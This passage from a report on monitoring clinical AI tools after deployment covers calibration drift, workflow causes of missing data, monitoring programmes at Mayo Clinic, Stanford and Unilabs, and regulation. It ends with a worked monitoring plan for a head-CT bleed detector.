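| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
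| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In the first six months, System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01, which could be due to chance, but its calibration slope fell to 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.94). A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have seen no clear problem during that time.

System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four, while its slope fell the least. Kopanitsa attributes this to changes in the imaging workflow and reports that the software did not always extract all the measurements it needed from the scans. New imaging equipment, as in the Scottish breast screening service, could also have this effect, but the paper doesn't mention any.

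Calibration may have appeared to change before ranking in Systems A to C partly because the calibration slope is more sensitive than the AUROC. A slope below 1 means that patients with and without the outcome differ less than their scores imply, which normally lowers the AUROC as well. If the log odds of System A's predictions followed bell curves that kept the same width, a slope of 0.88 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79, the lower end of the interval for the first six months (0.79 to 0.82). The ranking may therefore have started to worsen at the same time as calibration, but by too little for the AUROC to show it clearly.

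Some of the change may also have come from the launch itself. Across the four systems, the average slope was 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months, 0.11 below over the first six and 0.14 below over the first nine. Those averages fit an immediate drop of about 0.05 followed by a loss of about 0.02 a month. An immediate drop could occur if the stored records used for validation were more complete than the live data.

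The intercepts are harder to interpret because Kopanitsa doesn't explain how the study estimated them. Analysts usually fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, in which case −0.36 means that System A's risks were too high on average. But if the study estimated the slope and intercept together, the last column of the earlier table applies, and a patient with a stated risk of 10% has an actual risk of about 13%. Only about 9% of System A's predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care, so most stated risks were probably low. If so, joint estimation would mean that the system understated the risk for most patients.

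Under the usual definition, the average predicted risk must have risen, because the outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. A hospital can see such a rise on the day it happens, so it would also have been an earlier sign of trouble.

### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa measured missing inputs as the share of expected data fields that were unavailable when a system made a prediction. The study also tracked how late data arrived and how the availability of data fields changed.

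In Systems A and B, the share of missing inputs rose most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure at 08:00 and enters it at 10:00, a score calculated at 09:00 can't include it. If the software fills the gap with a normal value and the patient is in shock, the score will be too low. The increases were smaller in Systems C and D, where the gaps were mostly late laboratory results and incomplete scan measurements.

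A hospital can detect these gaps as soon as the system runs, but it needs outcomes to check calibration. If laboratory results for System C are delayed from 1 March, the hospital can see the gaps that day, but it may not have the last of March's diagnoses until late May. For System D, it cannot confirm that a patient has avoided an adverse outcome until the full 30 days have passed.

The number of outcomes also limits how soon a hospital can check calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. System D's data would have included more than 300 adverse outcomes a month, but a hospital with a tenth of that volume would need four to six months to reach 200.

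A change in the inputs doesn't always do much harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of a blood test for the enzyme LDH. In a simulation, the shift changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients after 18 months, and by more than 1 point in about 1%. The effect could have been much larger if the model had given the test more weight.

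### Did override rates follow calibration?

Kopanitsa used regression to measure how closely each possible cause moved with the calibration slope over time. In the table, −0.42 means that when missing inputs were one standard deviation higher, the slope was typically 0.42 standard deviations lower. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
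|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in available data fields | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome prevalence | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Change in demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |
| Alert acknowledgement or override | −0.07* | −0.06* | No data | No data |

Calibration got much worse in Systems A and B, but clinicians' acknowledgement and override rates showed no clear relationship with it (last row). A hospital that relied only on those rates to monitor the tools' accuracy would have had little warning. This is plausible, because a clinician who sees one patient at a time can hardly notice that a stated risk of 10% now means an actual risk of 7%.

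The evidence is limited, though. The confidence intervals run from −0.16 to 0.02 for System A and from −0.15 to 0.03 for System B, so the association could be about as strong as the one for prevalence. The measure combines acknowledgements with overrides, which can mean opposite things. It is also unclear what counted as an acknowledgement in System A, which gave ward teams a list of high-risk patients to review.

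Clinicians might also take months to react to a tool that is getting worse. Kopanitsa tested whether missing inputs, late data and changes in available fields preceded a fall in calibration by one or two time intervals, but does not describe a similar test for overrides. The paper also does not compare override rates with the share of alerts that were correct, which clinicians are more likely to notice than the calibration slope. The result is a reason not to use override rates in place of a calibration check, but override rates could still reveal other problems.

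### Does workflow matter more than patient mix?

Kopanitsa concludes that changes in workflow were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in the patients were. The result held whichever system the analysis left out. Workflow measures explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation, compared with 5% to 7% for patient measures. Missing inputs and late data kept their negative association in all 12 versions of the regression, while demographics kept theirs in only six.

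But the patients may not have changed much. The outcome rate moved by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any system, for example from 6.4% to 7.0% in System B. A study of such a stable period can't show what would happen if a pandemic or a hospital merger brought in very different patients. Kopanitsa acknowledges that population change could still matter.

The measures of patient mix were also crude. They covered demographics, outcome prevalence and other available case-mix data that the paper doesn't list. Patients could have become sicker without a change in their average age. Some of the effect might then have been attributed to workflow, because staff on a ward with sicker patients may take longer to enter data. The workflow group also contained more measures than the patient group, which gave it more chances to explain the variation.

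Even differences in patients and differences in workflow can be hard to tell apart. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examines a readmission-prediction model trained at an academic hospital and then applied at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. It reports that the two hospitals had extracted one of the inputs, a field about patients' encounters, in different ways, although a loss of accuracy could easily have been attributed to differences between their patients.

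Trends over time are a more serious problem. If missing inputs rise steadily for two years while calibration steadily worsens, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's main regression includes time, which removes a straight-line trend but not a curved one. Testing whether missing inputs came first doesn't solve this, because when both trends are steady, last month's missing inputs will also correlate with this month's calibration. Each system supplied at most 24 monthly values, and neighbouring months tend to be similar, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

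The outcomes could also have changed. Transfers to intensive care depend on hospital policy and free beds, and successful treatment after an alert can make a correct prediction look wrong, as can happen with sepsis.

A better test would compare predictions from the same month made with complete data and with missing inputs. If missing inputs were the main cause, calibration should have stayed much better when the data were complete. Staff may collect more data on sicker patients, so the comparison would need to match patients by severity. Kopanitsa linked the data for each prediction, so this analysis may be possible, but the paper doesn't report one.

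The paper has a single author, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the data are restricted and the systems are anonymous. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that had been retrained or given new thresholds, which may have left out those that the organisation maintained best. The study therefore doesn't show how common deterioration is, even though all four systems deteriorated.

### What other studies found over time

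Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found more stable performance at two German hospitals. They trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The AUROC didn't change significantly for any condition at either hospital. At one hospital, the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted, but the average calibration error didn't clearly grow from year to year. The kidney injury models stayed well calibrated at both hospitals.

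The researchers suggest that the way hospitals record diagnoses could explain the difference. They identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which depend on coding practice, and kidney injury from criteria that use laboratory values. Kopanitsa's System B relied on clinical diagnoses of sepsis, so a change in how doctors diagnose it could have affected its calibration too.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also found that the models were as useful for clinical decisions as before, but staff might have disagreed. At the first hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The researchers measured usefulness by net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones. At the hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one correct alert offsets about 36 false ones, so even a large increase in false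 alerts has little effect on net benefit.

The researchers think the extra alerts probably came from the growing number of observations in patients' records, which fits Kopanitsa's emphasis on workflow. But records also grew at the second hospital, where alert rates stayed level.

*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* also reports that its model continued to perform well when researchers extended the test period from three months to eleven. The paper describes this extension as informal. It measured how many alerts were correct and how early they came, which can't show whether the model's predicted risks were still accurate.

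Differences between patients play a larger role in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. The researchers found significant data shifts due to demographics, hospital type, admission source and important laboratory tests. These results don't contradict Kopanitsa's, because comparing different types of hospital will reveal more differences between patients than following one organisation through a stable period.

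Calibration can also drift outside hospital workflows. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to US health surveys up to 2024. The AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.85, but by 2024 there were 79 cases for every 100 the model predicted. The intercept was −0.36, the same as System A's, although delays by nurses or laboratories could not have affected the data.

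*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a much smaller study, found no significant differences in measured characteristics between 152 later patients and the original group. The AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58. This supports the idea that calibration can fail without an obvious change in patients, although 152 patients are too few to rule out moderate differences.

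Calibration doesn't always change before ranking does, and it can change in different ways. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* tested two models on data from later years of the same service. The model that predicted treatment completion ranked patients about as well as before but predicted too many completions. The model that predicted early dropout got worse at ranking patients, and its calibration slope also fell.

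### Recalibrating or retraining

Which correction can work depends on what has changed. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care units in Silesia, the model still ranked patients well and its calibration slope stayed near 1, but it began to predict too many deaths. Re-estimating the baseline risk can correct that. Systems A and B would have needed a correction to the slope as well.

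Neither correction changes the order of patients by predicted risk, as Van Calster and colleagues point out for the ovarian cancer model, so neither would have restored System D's ranking. Recalibration is also a poor substitute for repairing a data feed. If late results caused the errors, a correction based on all patients would distort the predicted risks of those whose results arrived on time.

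Retraining can improve the ranking but may also change predictions for individual patients. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated updates using data from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. Models retrained on all the earlier data had the most stable predictions. Retraining on only the latest batch made performance fluctuate more and widened the differences between groups of patients. Leaving the original model unchanged was not always the worst choice.

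## Who does the monitoring: Mayo Clinic's programme and the FDA's plans

A hospital can spot missing inputs on the day they occur, as the Russian study suggested, but only if someone is assigned to check for them. At Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, the team that builds the imaging AI also monitors it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team looks after 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week.

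Twelve of the algorithms outline organs, vessels or other structures on scans, and some also measure them. The other five process images, for example by removing noise. Radiologists therefore usually judge whether an outline or image is good enough. For four algorithms, they record that judgement in Mayo's own image viewer, ROCKET, by clicking accept, rework or reject. Imaging specialists correct the outlines from four others before clinicians use them. Staff also look at the output of the remaining nine, but the system doesn't record a formal response.

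### Daily alerts, weekly counts and yearly reviews

Mayo put its first algorithm into full use in 2019 but only began writing a monitoring plan for each algorithm in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often discovered missing results themselves, which delayed their reports.

Software now emails IT staff daily about problems such as failed runs or high memory use. Staff can also submit a ticket when they see a bad result. The tickets are necessary because the automatic alerts can't detect when a run finishes without an error but marks the wrong part of the body.

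Every week, the team reviews the number of runs, the failures, and any changes in the images and patients. It plots the counts on control charts with limits based on earlier calendar years, so an algorithm in its first year has no such limits. For scanner settings and patient characteristics, the limits come from the data the team used to develop the algorithm. A new scanner model or a value outside the range seen before triggers an alert.

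A steering committee requires a yearly review of each algorithm. The team analyses the failures and asks users whether the tool still meets their needs. In 2024, users of AutoFuse, which aligns PET scans with CT or MRI scans, said it saved them a lot of time but didn't work with enough radioactive tracers. The team made support for more tracers its next improvement.

### What the monitoring caught

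Weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. One maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans, and the other outlines the prostate on CT scans for radiotherapy. Mayo's routing software reads labels attached to each scan to decide which algorithms to run. Someone had changed the description on the brain scans, so the software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the nerve-fibre algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules.

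The prostate scans still had the right descriptions, but a change in Mayo's technical architecture stopped them from reaching the algorithm. Mayo already used another model that could do the same job, so the team retired this one.

Neither algorithm had become less accurate, and an accuracy check would not have caught the failures because there were no new results to examine. A count of all runs would also have missed them, because the two algorithms together normally ran about 61 times a week, or 0.6% of the total. A single algorithm that measures body composition accounted for 78%. Counting each algorithm's runs separately made the failures obvious. For the least used algorithms, though, a week with no runs may not indicate a failure. If an algorithm averages three runs a week and the runs occur independently, chance alone will produce two or three such weeks a year.

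The team also noticed a jump in ROCKET clicks on the body composition results. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm had been clicking on both because of the way the viewer listed them. On a dashboard, this would look like growing use of the body composition tool. The mistaken clicks could also have added body composition results to patients' records. The team explained the problem to the user and improved its training materials.

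The hardest failure to explain involved an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. An average over many months can easily hide such a rise. If 2% of runs fail in each of 24 months and 15% fail in the next, the 25-month average is only about 2.5%.

Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each case looked different. The team saw the pattern only when it analysed the cases together for the annual review. Many of the failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, but some scans from those machines worked. The cause was the large images and thin slices the machines often produced. Failed runs also wasted time. Specialists had a median turnaround of 19 minutes with an AI outline to correct, compared with 44 minutes without one. A large image often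 ran for more than an hour before failing.

The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model for them. The exclusion reduced failures but did not improve the algorithm's handling of such scans. A hospital that tracked only the failure rate would see an improvement, even though some patients' scans no longer got an AI result.

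Cook and colleagues say that monitoring helped them find problems earlier. Their examples make this plausible, but the paper doesn't compare detection times before and after 2024. It also doesn't report how any algorithm's accuracy changed over time, although the team could measure this for three algorithms because it saves the specialists' corrected outlines for them.

### Why runs and clicks don't equal use

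Mayo measures use in four ways, none of which counts how often an output affected a clinician's work.

| Measure | Why it can overstate use | Why it can understate use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The software processes scans automatically, even if nobody looks at the result | – |
| ROCKET clicks (four algorithms) | Users can click on results they don't need | Radiologists can use a result without clicking |
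| Orders (two algorithms) | The algorithm won't run if the radiologist chose an unsuitable scan protocol | It will run without an order if the protocol is suitable |
| Mentions in reports | – | Radiologists edit the templates and often don't mention processed images |

These errors matter more when they change over time. Suppose an algorithm runs on 8,000 scans a week, and radiologists use 2,000 of the results but click on only 1,000 of them. The radiologists then lose confidence and use only 1,000 results, but after a reminder to click, they click on 900 of them. Real use has halved, yet the number of runs is unchanged and clicks have fallen by only a tenth.

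### The Stanford and Unilabs programmes

Mayo's published results mostly cover whether the software ran. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both traditional and generative AI. The framework covers system integrity, performance and impact. Each tool's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

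Impact means whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients. A tool can run on every case and remain accurate without affecting care. In the Nairobi trial, AI Consult had no clear effect on treatment failure, which usage counts could not have shown. Stanford uses its monitoring results to decide whether to update, modify or retire a tool.

Unilabs, a diagnostics company, has 15 AI tools in seven countries and more than a thousand users. Geraldine Dean, its AI clinical lead, described its programme at a webinar. She said she worried "more about human drift than AI drift", meaning changes in how clinicians use the tools. Balci reported her remarks in *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, an article for deepc, which sells monitoring software.

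| | Mayo Clinic | Stanford Health Care | Unilabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it running? | Failed runs, weekly counts | Uptime, errors, effects of other IT changes | Share of cases with a result, speed |
| Is it still accurate? | Changes in images and patients, corrected outlines | Accuracy as medical practice changes | Results compared with those at validation |
| How do people use it, and does it help? | Clicks, yearly feedback | Benefit to clinicians and patients | Automation bias, underuse, selective use |

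Dean's team tested the agree/disagree button on a set of cases in which the radiologists and the AI were known to agree every time, but the button data showed only 70% agreement. Balci doesn't explain the gap, but some radiologists may have skipped the button or chosen the wrong option. If the figure later rose to 85%, that might only mean people had learned to use the button.

The team is also testing language models that extract findings from reports. For a neurological tool with more than a hundred findings per case, a language model took three days to extract the findings from 100,000 cases, while a human review was still unfinished after 64 days. In a test on 1,000 scans for clots in the lungs, the language model's figures were closer to the verdicts of four independent radiologists than the button data were. That test involved a simple yes-or-no finding, so a hospital would still need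 to check the accuracy of extraction for the neurological tool, which is a much harder task.

### Building a tool and buying one

Mayo's team knows what data it used to develop each algorithm and can build a replacement. A hospital that buys a tool usually sees only the tool's inputs, its outputs and what clinicians do next. If the outputs change, staff may not know whether the vendor altered the model, and they can't retrain it themselves.

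But most of the problems at Mayo arose outside the algorithms. A hospital that had bought its tools could have found both zero counts the same way, and its own staff could have corrected the scan descriptions. The vendor might have noticed that scans had stopped arriving, but it couldn't easily have told a renamed scan from a broken scanner or a cancelled contract. Only the artery algorithm needed a new model, and even then Mayo found the cause in its own records of image size and slice thickness. A buyer could have excluded the large images but would have had to ask the vendor to make the tool work on them.

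Buyers can also check accuracy without seeing inside the tool. SIIM's *Effective Strategies for Post-Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology* describes a team that uses a private version of ChatGPT to compare radiology reports with an algorithm's output and sends disagreements to reviewers. This method misses cases where the report and the algorithm make the same mistake.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* presents the Ensemble Monitoring Model, a check that Stanford researchers have proposed for use while the radiologist is reading a scan. The model estimates how much confidence to place in each output of a separate AI tool that detects brain bleeds. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, recommends it for signalling low confidence in real time and diagnosing failures. High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because both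 systems may be wrong about the same scan.

### Vendors, hospitals or an independent body

The American Hospital Association, the main trade association for US hospitals, writes in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It argues that hospitals do assess their AI tools but that the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws harder to find. It wants standards for vendors that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed, with the closest monitoring for the riskiest tools.

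The association represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, which would save money if vendors did the monitoring. Its argument is strongest for faults in the model, which only the vendor can correct. It is weaker for renamed scans, late laboratory results and clinicians who stop checking flags, because the hospital has the evidence of those problems.

Vendors' record so far is another reason for caution. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, and none met the existing legal requirements for post-market surveillance, according to the European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology*. These 13 companies may not represent the industry.

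Monitoring by hospitals is also inconsistent. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous check for drift. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from interviews that most institutions or research groups used ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had begun with a yearly check.

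*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a division of labour in which developers track drift and system stability, while organisations that adopt professional tools check that those tools are safe in clinical work. But a developer can detect drift at a hospital only if it receives that hospital's data, and the paper acknowledges that data often stay within separate organisations. Hospitals and vendors also have to agree on who does what. The Digital Medicine Society says they negotiate from scratch because requirements differ between hospitals and vendors interpret them differently, and it proposes standard terms.

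Luis and colleagues, who tested the FAMOS platform at two NHS trusts, argue for independent monitoring. They say that vendors' own figures may not reflect local conditions or how clinicians use a tool, and that one platform for several vendors' products could cost less than a separate system for each. They haven't measured the saving, and one of them runs the company that makes FAMOS.

The US FDA has awarded a contract to ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit. ECRI announced the award on 3 December (ECRI, 2026), but its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use over time and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no participating hospitals, so hospitals can't yet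 rely on this project to monitor their tools.

ECRI also collects reports of incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or put a patient at risk. It investigates each incident and shares its findings with whoever reported it. The reports could reveal that hospitals in different states have had the same problem. But people report only what they notice, and a gradual loss of calibration is easy to miss.

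Schabacker also questioned the value of human review that nobody audits. A hospital may require a clinician to look at every X-ray an AI has interpreted and still not know how often the clinician catches a serious error. An outside body could supply a method for checking this, but each hospital would still need to arrange the audit and decide who has the authority to stop a tool.

### The cost for small hospitals

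Mayo has its own routing software, image viewer and computing clusters, and its monitoring paper has 24 authors. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each tool. It says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Radiologists in both the US and Europe told Chow and colleagues about a shortage of resources. Keyes and colleagues list cost among the obstacles to adopting Stanford's framework elsewhere.

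The American Hospital Association says that some rural and other safety-net hospitals lack the staff to govern and measure AI tools, and that many have therefore not deployed any. A strict monitoring requirement could keep these hospitals from using AI, but their patients could be exposed to unchecked tools if there were no requirement. The association asks federal agencies to work together on training, technical help and possible grants.

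Pooling data across hospitals would also help small hospitals, which may each take years to collect enough cases to measure accuracy. A pooled system should quickly detect a bad software update that affects everyone, but it is less suited to local faults. If one of 20 equally busy hospitals stops sending scans to a tool, the combined count falls by only 5%. Even a small hospital therefore needs its own weekly count of scans, which requires much less expertise than an accuracy study.

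### The rules in December 2026

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA (2025) sought information on best practices, including ways to detect and respond to changes in performance, and set a deadline of 1 December. The notice was not guidance and gave hospitals and vendors no new duties. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* outlines the agency's own research programme on monitoring methods.

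Manufacturers of AI devices must already report adverse events, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. But the American Hospital Association notes that the reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and none for risks specific to AI. A gradual loss of calibration doesn't fit easily into these categories. The association suggests adding algorithm stability and differences between the training data and the patients served.

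The FDA's August 2025 final guidance on planned changes tells manufacturers what to include if they want to update an AI device without a new submission. It covers changes the manufacturer makes, so it doesn't address a tool that stays the same while its patients or data change. Draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device discusses monitoring after approval, according to HMP Global Learning Network's 2026 conference summary, *Accelerating Adoption of Digital Health Technologies*.

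Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. The Congressional Research Service notes that some groups want new powers, while others consider the existing ones adequate.

Some decision-support software falls outside these rules because the law doesn't class it as a medical device. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards won't apply to this software. The association says hospitals often build such tools for a particular problem and a short period, such as six months, so monitoring may be impractical. But the Russian study found that a tool can deteriorate in six months. If the FDA agrees to the exemption, it will have no standard for these tools that supports the association's demand that vendors take responsibility.

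Another US proposal, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the certification criteria for health software, including requirements on decision support, according to ECRI's *AI Resources*.

The law on tools that hospitals build for themselves is also in dispute. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating these systems like commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

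In the European Union, medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for providers of high-risk AI, under Article 72, and separate duties for the organisations that use it. Balci lists the users' duties as monitoring, human oversight and keeping logs. Under the Act's timetable, the high-risk rules won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest, although Balci treats the users' duties as already binding. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that vendors and hospitals explicitly divide the monitoring work when they agree a purchase. It lists how physicians override the algorithm among the things to monitor.

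In Great Britain, regulations that took effect in June 2025 strengthened manufacturers' duty to monitor medical devices after sale. In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists published non-binding guidance for hospitals on monitoring imaging AI after deployment. It includes case studies of a misdiagnosis in children when staff used a tool outside its intended purpose, an audit of a tool that detects collapsed lungs, and the effects of a software or scanner update.

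## How to design and read a local monitoring plan

Rules and guidance still leave each hospital to write its own monitoring plan. For example, a general hospital might buy an AI tool to detect bleeding on head CT scans. In this example, the hospital performs 10,000 head CT scans a year, and 500 (5%) show a bleed. The tool flags about 550 scans a year, or 11 a week, and radiologists see the flags as they read the scans. These numbers largely determine how soon the hospital can notice a change.

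### Records and a baseline

From the first day, the hospital should store these details for every scan:

- the date and time, and the patient's age and route of arrival
- the scanner and its software version
- the tool's version, threshold and output, and when the output reached the radiologist
- the conclusion of the signed report, and a code for the radiologist who signed it

The hospital has to secure some of this in the purchase contract. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that buyers demand evidence of how the tool fails, the right to test it silently, and access to its logs. The paper is about language models that advise clinicians, but this advice applies here too. The hospital should also ask for notice of every update and for the numerical score behind each output.

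Before launch, the tool runs in shadow mode for three months, which covers about 2,500 scans and 125 bleeds. This is the hospital's only chance to compare the tool with radiologists it hasn't influenced. If the tool catches 90% of the 125 bleeds, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

Flag acceptance needs a separate baseline because it can't be measured until clinicians see the flags. The hospital takes this baseline from the first three months of live use and keeps it fixed. If it compared each quarter only with the one before, a slow decline might never look large enough to investigate.

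### What to measure, and how often

The hospital sets its alarm limits before launch. If staff chose them after seeing the results, they could explain away almost anything.

| Layer | Measure | Expected | Review | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Scans with a result before the report is signed | 98% | Daily | A day with no results, or a week below 95% |
| Inputs | Scanner, software version, slice thickness, age, route of arrival | As in the baseline | Weekly | Any new scanner or version, or a clear change in the patients |
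| Outputs | Flags in a week | 11 | Weekly | Fewer than 2 or more than 20 |
| Outputs | Flags in four weeks, with separate limits for each scanner | 42 | Every four weeks | Fewer than 24 or more than 61 |
| Agreement | Flags accepted, adjusted for case mix | 81% | Quarterly | Below 71% or above 91% |
| Agreement | Bleeds reported without a flag | 15 | Quarterly | More than 26 |
| Outcomes | Sensitivity, from a blinded audit | 90% | Yearly | Below 85.5% |

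The limits for outputs and agreement are about three standard errors from the expected value. With 137 flags in a quarter, the standard error of an 81% acceptance rate is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 137), or 3.4 percentage points. With only 11 flags in a week, it would be 12 points and the limits would run from about 45% to 100%, so a weekly acceptance chart would be almost useless here. A hospital with ten times as many scans could use the quarterly limits every nine days.

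Acceptance also has an upper limit because a rise can mean automation bias. Each of the two agreement measures covers one direction of override, and a single agreement rate would combine them. A cumulative sum chart, used with these limits, can detect slower changes. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes most seasonal effects.

### Adjusting acceptance for case mix

Suppose radiologists accept 60% of flags on inpatients and 90% of flags in the emergency department. A new ward then opens, and the inpatient share of flags rises from 30% to 60%.

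| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient share of flags | 30% | 60% |
| Acceptance, inpatients | 60% | 60% |
| Acceptance, emergency | 90% | 90% |
| Overall acceptance | 81% | 72% |

Overall acceptance drops by 9 points even though radiologists treat each group exactly as before. To remove the effect of the mix, the hospital applies the old shares to the new rates:

standardised acceptance = (0.3 × new inpatient rate) + (0.7 × new emergency rate)

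This gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%, so the whole drop came from the change in mix.

Now suppose that emergency acceptance also falls, from 90% to 70%. Overall acceptance is then 64%, and the standardised rate is 67%, which is below the alarm limit. Weighting by the old mix attributes 14 of the 17 lost points to a change within the groups, while weighting by the new mix attributes only 8 (the fall from 72% to 64%). Neither split is the correct one, so the hospital should always look at the separate rates too, which here show a 20-point fall in the emergency department and none on the wards.

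Standardising can also magnify noise. If only five of a quarter's flags came from the emergency department, they would still carry 70% of the weight, and a single rejection among them would move the standardised rate by 14 percentage points. In that case the hospital should combine several quarters.

Route of arrival is a sensible first adjustment because disease rates can differ widely between routes. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* reports an internal evaluation of 8,935 head scans at Stanford in 2024. Bleeding appeared on 34.8% of inpatient scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. Standardising by route of arrival won't correct for changes in the patients within each group, for example if the emergency department starts to receive more severe injuries.

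### Errors that the radiologist and the AI share

To measure accuracy, experts have to re-read a sample of scans. Reviewing only the scans where the AI and the radiologist disagree takes the least work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software found discrepancies between the AI's output and the radiologist's report in 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. One radiologist reviewed them all in under five hours and found 47 with clinically relevant missed findings. A large trial of chest X-ray AI, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, completed 26,505 such reviews, covering 94% of the disagreements.

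These reviews can help patients, but they can't find a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI missed. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers 3,902 head scans, has the same limitation. Two radiologists and three AI tools all marked 3,517 of the scans as clear, and experts adjudicated only the other 385, confirming 176 bleeds. If one in 1,000 of the scans marked clear contained a bleed, the total would be three or four too low, and the measured sensitivity of the radiologists and the AI tools would be slightly too high.

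In the invented hospital, a year's scans might divide as follows.

| | Scans | With a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 446 | 440 |
| AI positive, radiologist negative | 104 | 10 |
| AI negative, radiologist positive | 60 | 40 |
| Both negative | 9,390 | 10 |

The AI catches 450 of the 500 bleeds, a sensitivity of 90%. If experts reviewed only the 164 disagreements and assumed that every agreed case was right, they would estimate it at 92%.

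Suppose the AI then gets worse, and radiologists have come to rely on it. They and the AI now both miss 50 bleeds that both used to catch. The AI's true sensitivity falls to 80%, but the estimate from reviewing disagreements is still 91%. The overall agreement rate stays at 98.4%, and flag acceptance falls only from 81% to 79%. The number of flags falls by about 12 a quarter, well within normal variation. Of the plan's measures, only an audit that includes agreed cases would probably detect the decline.

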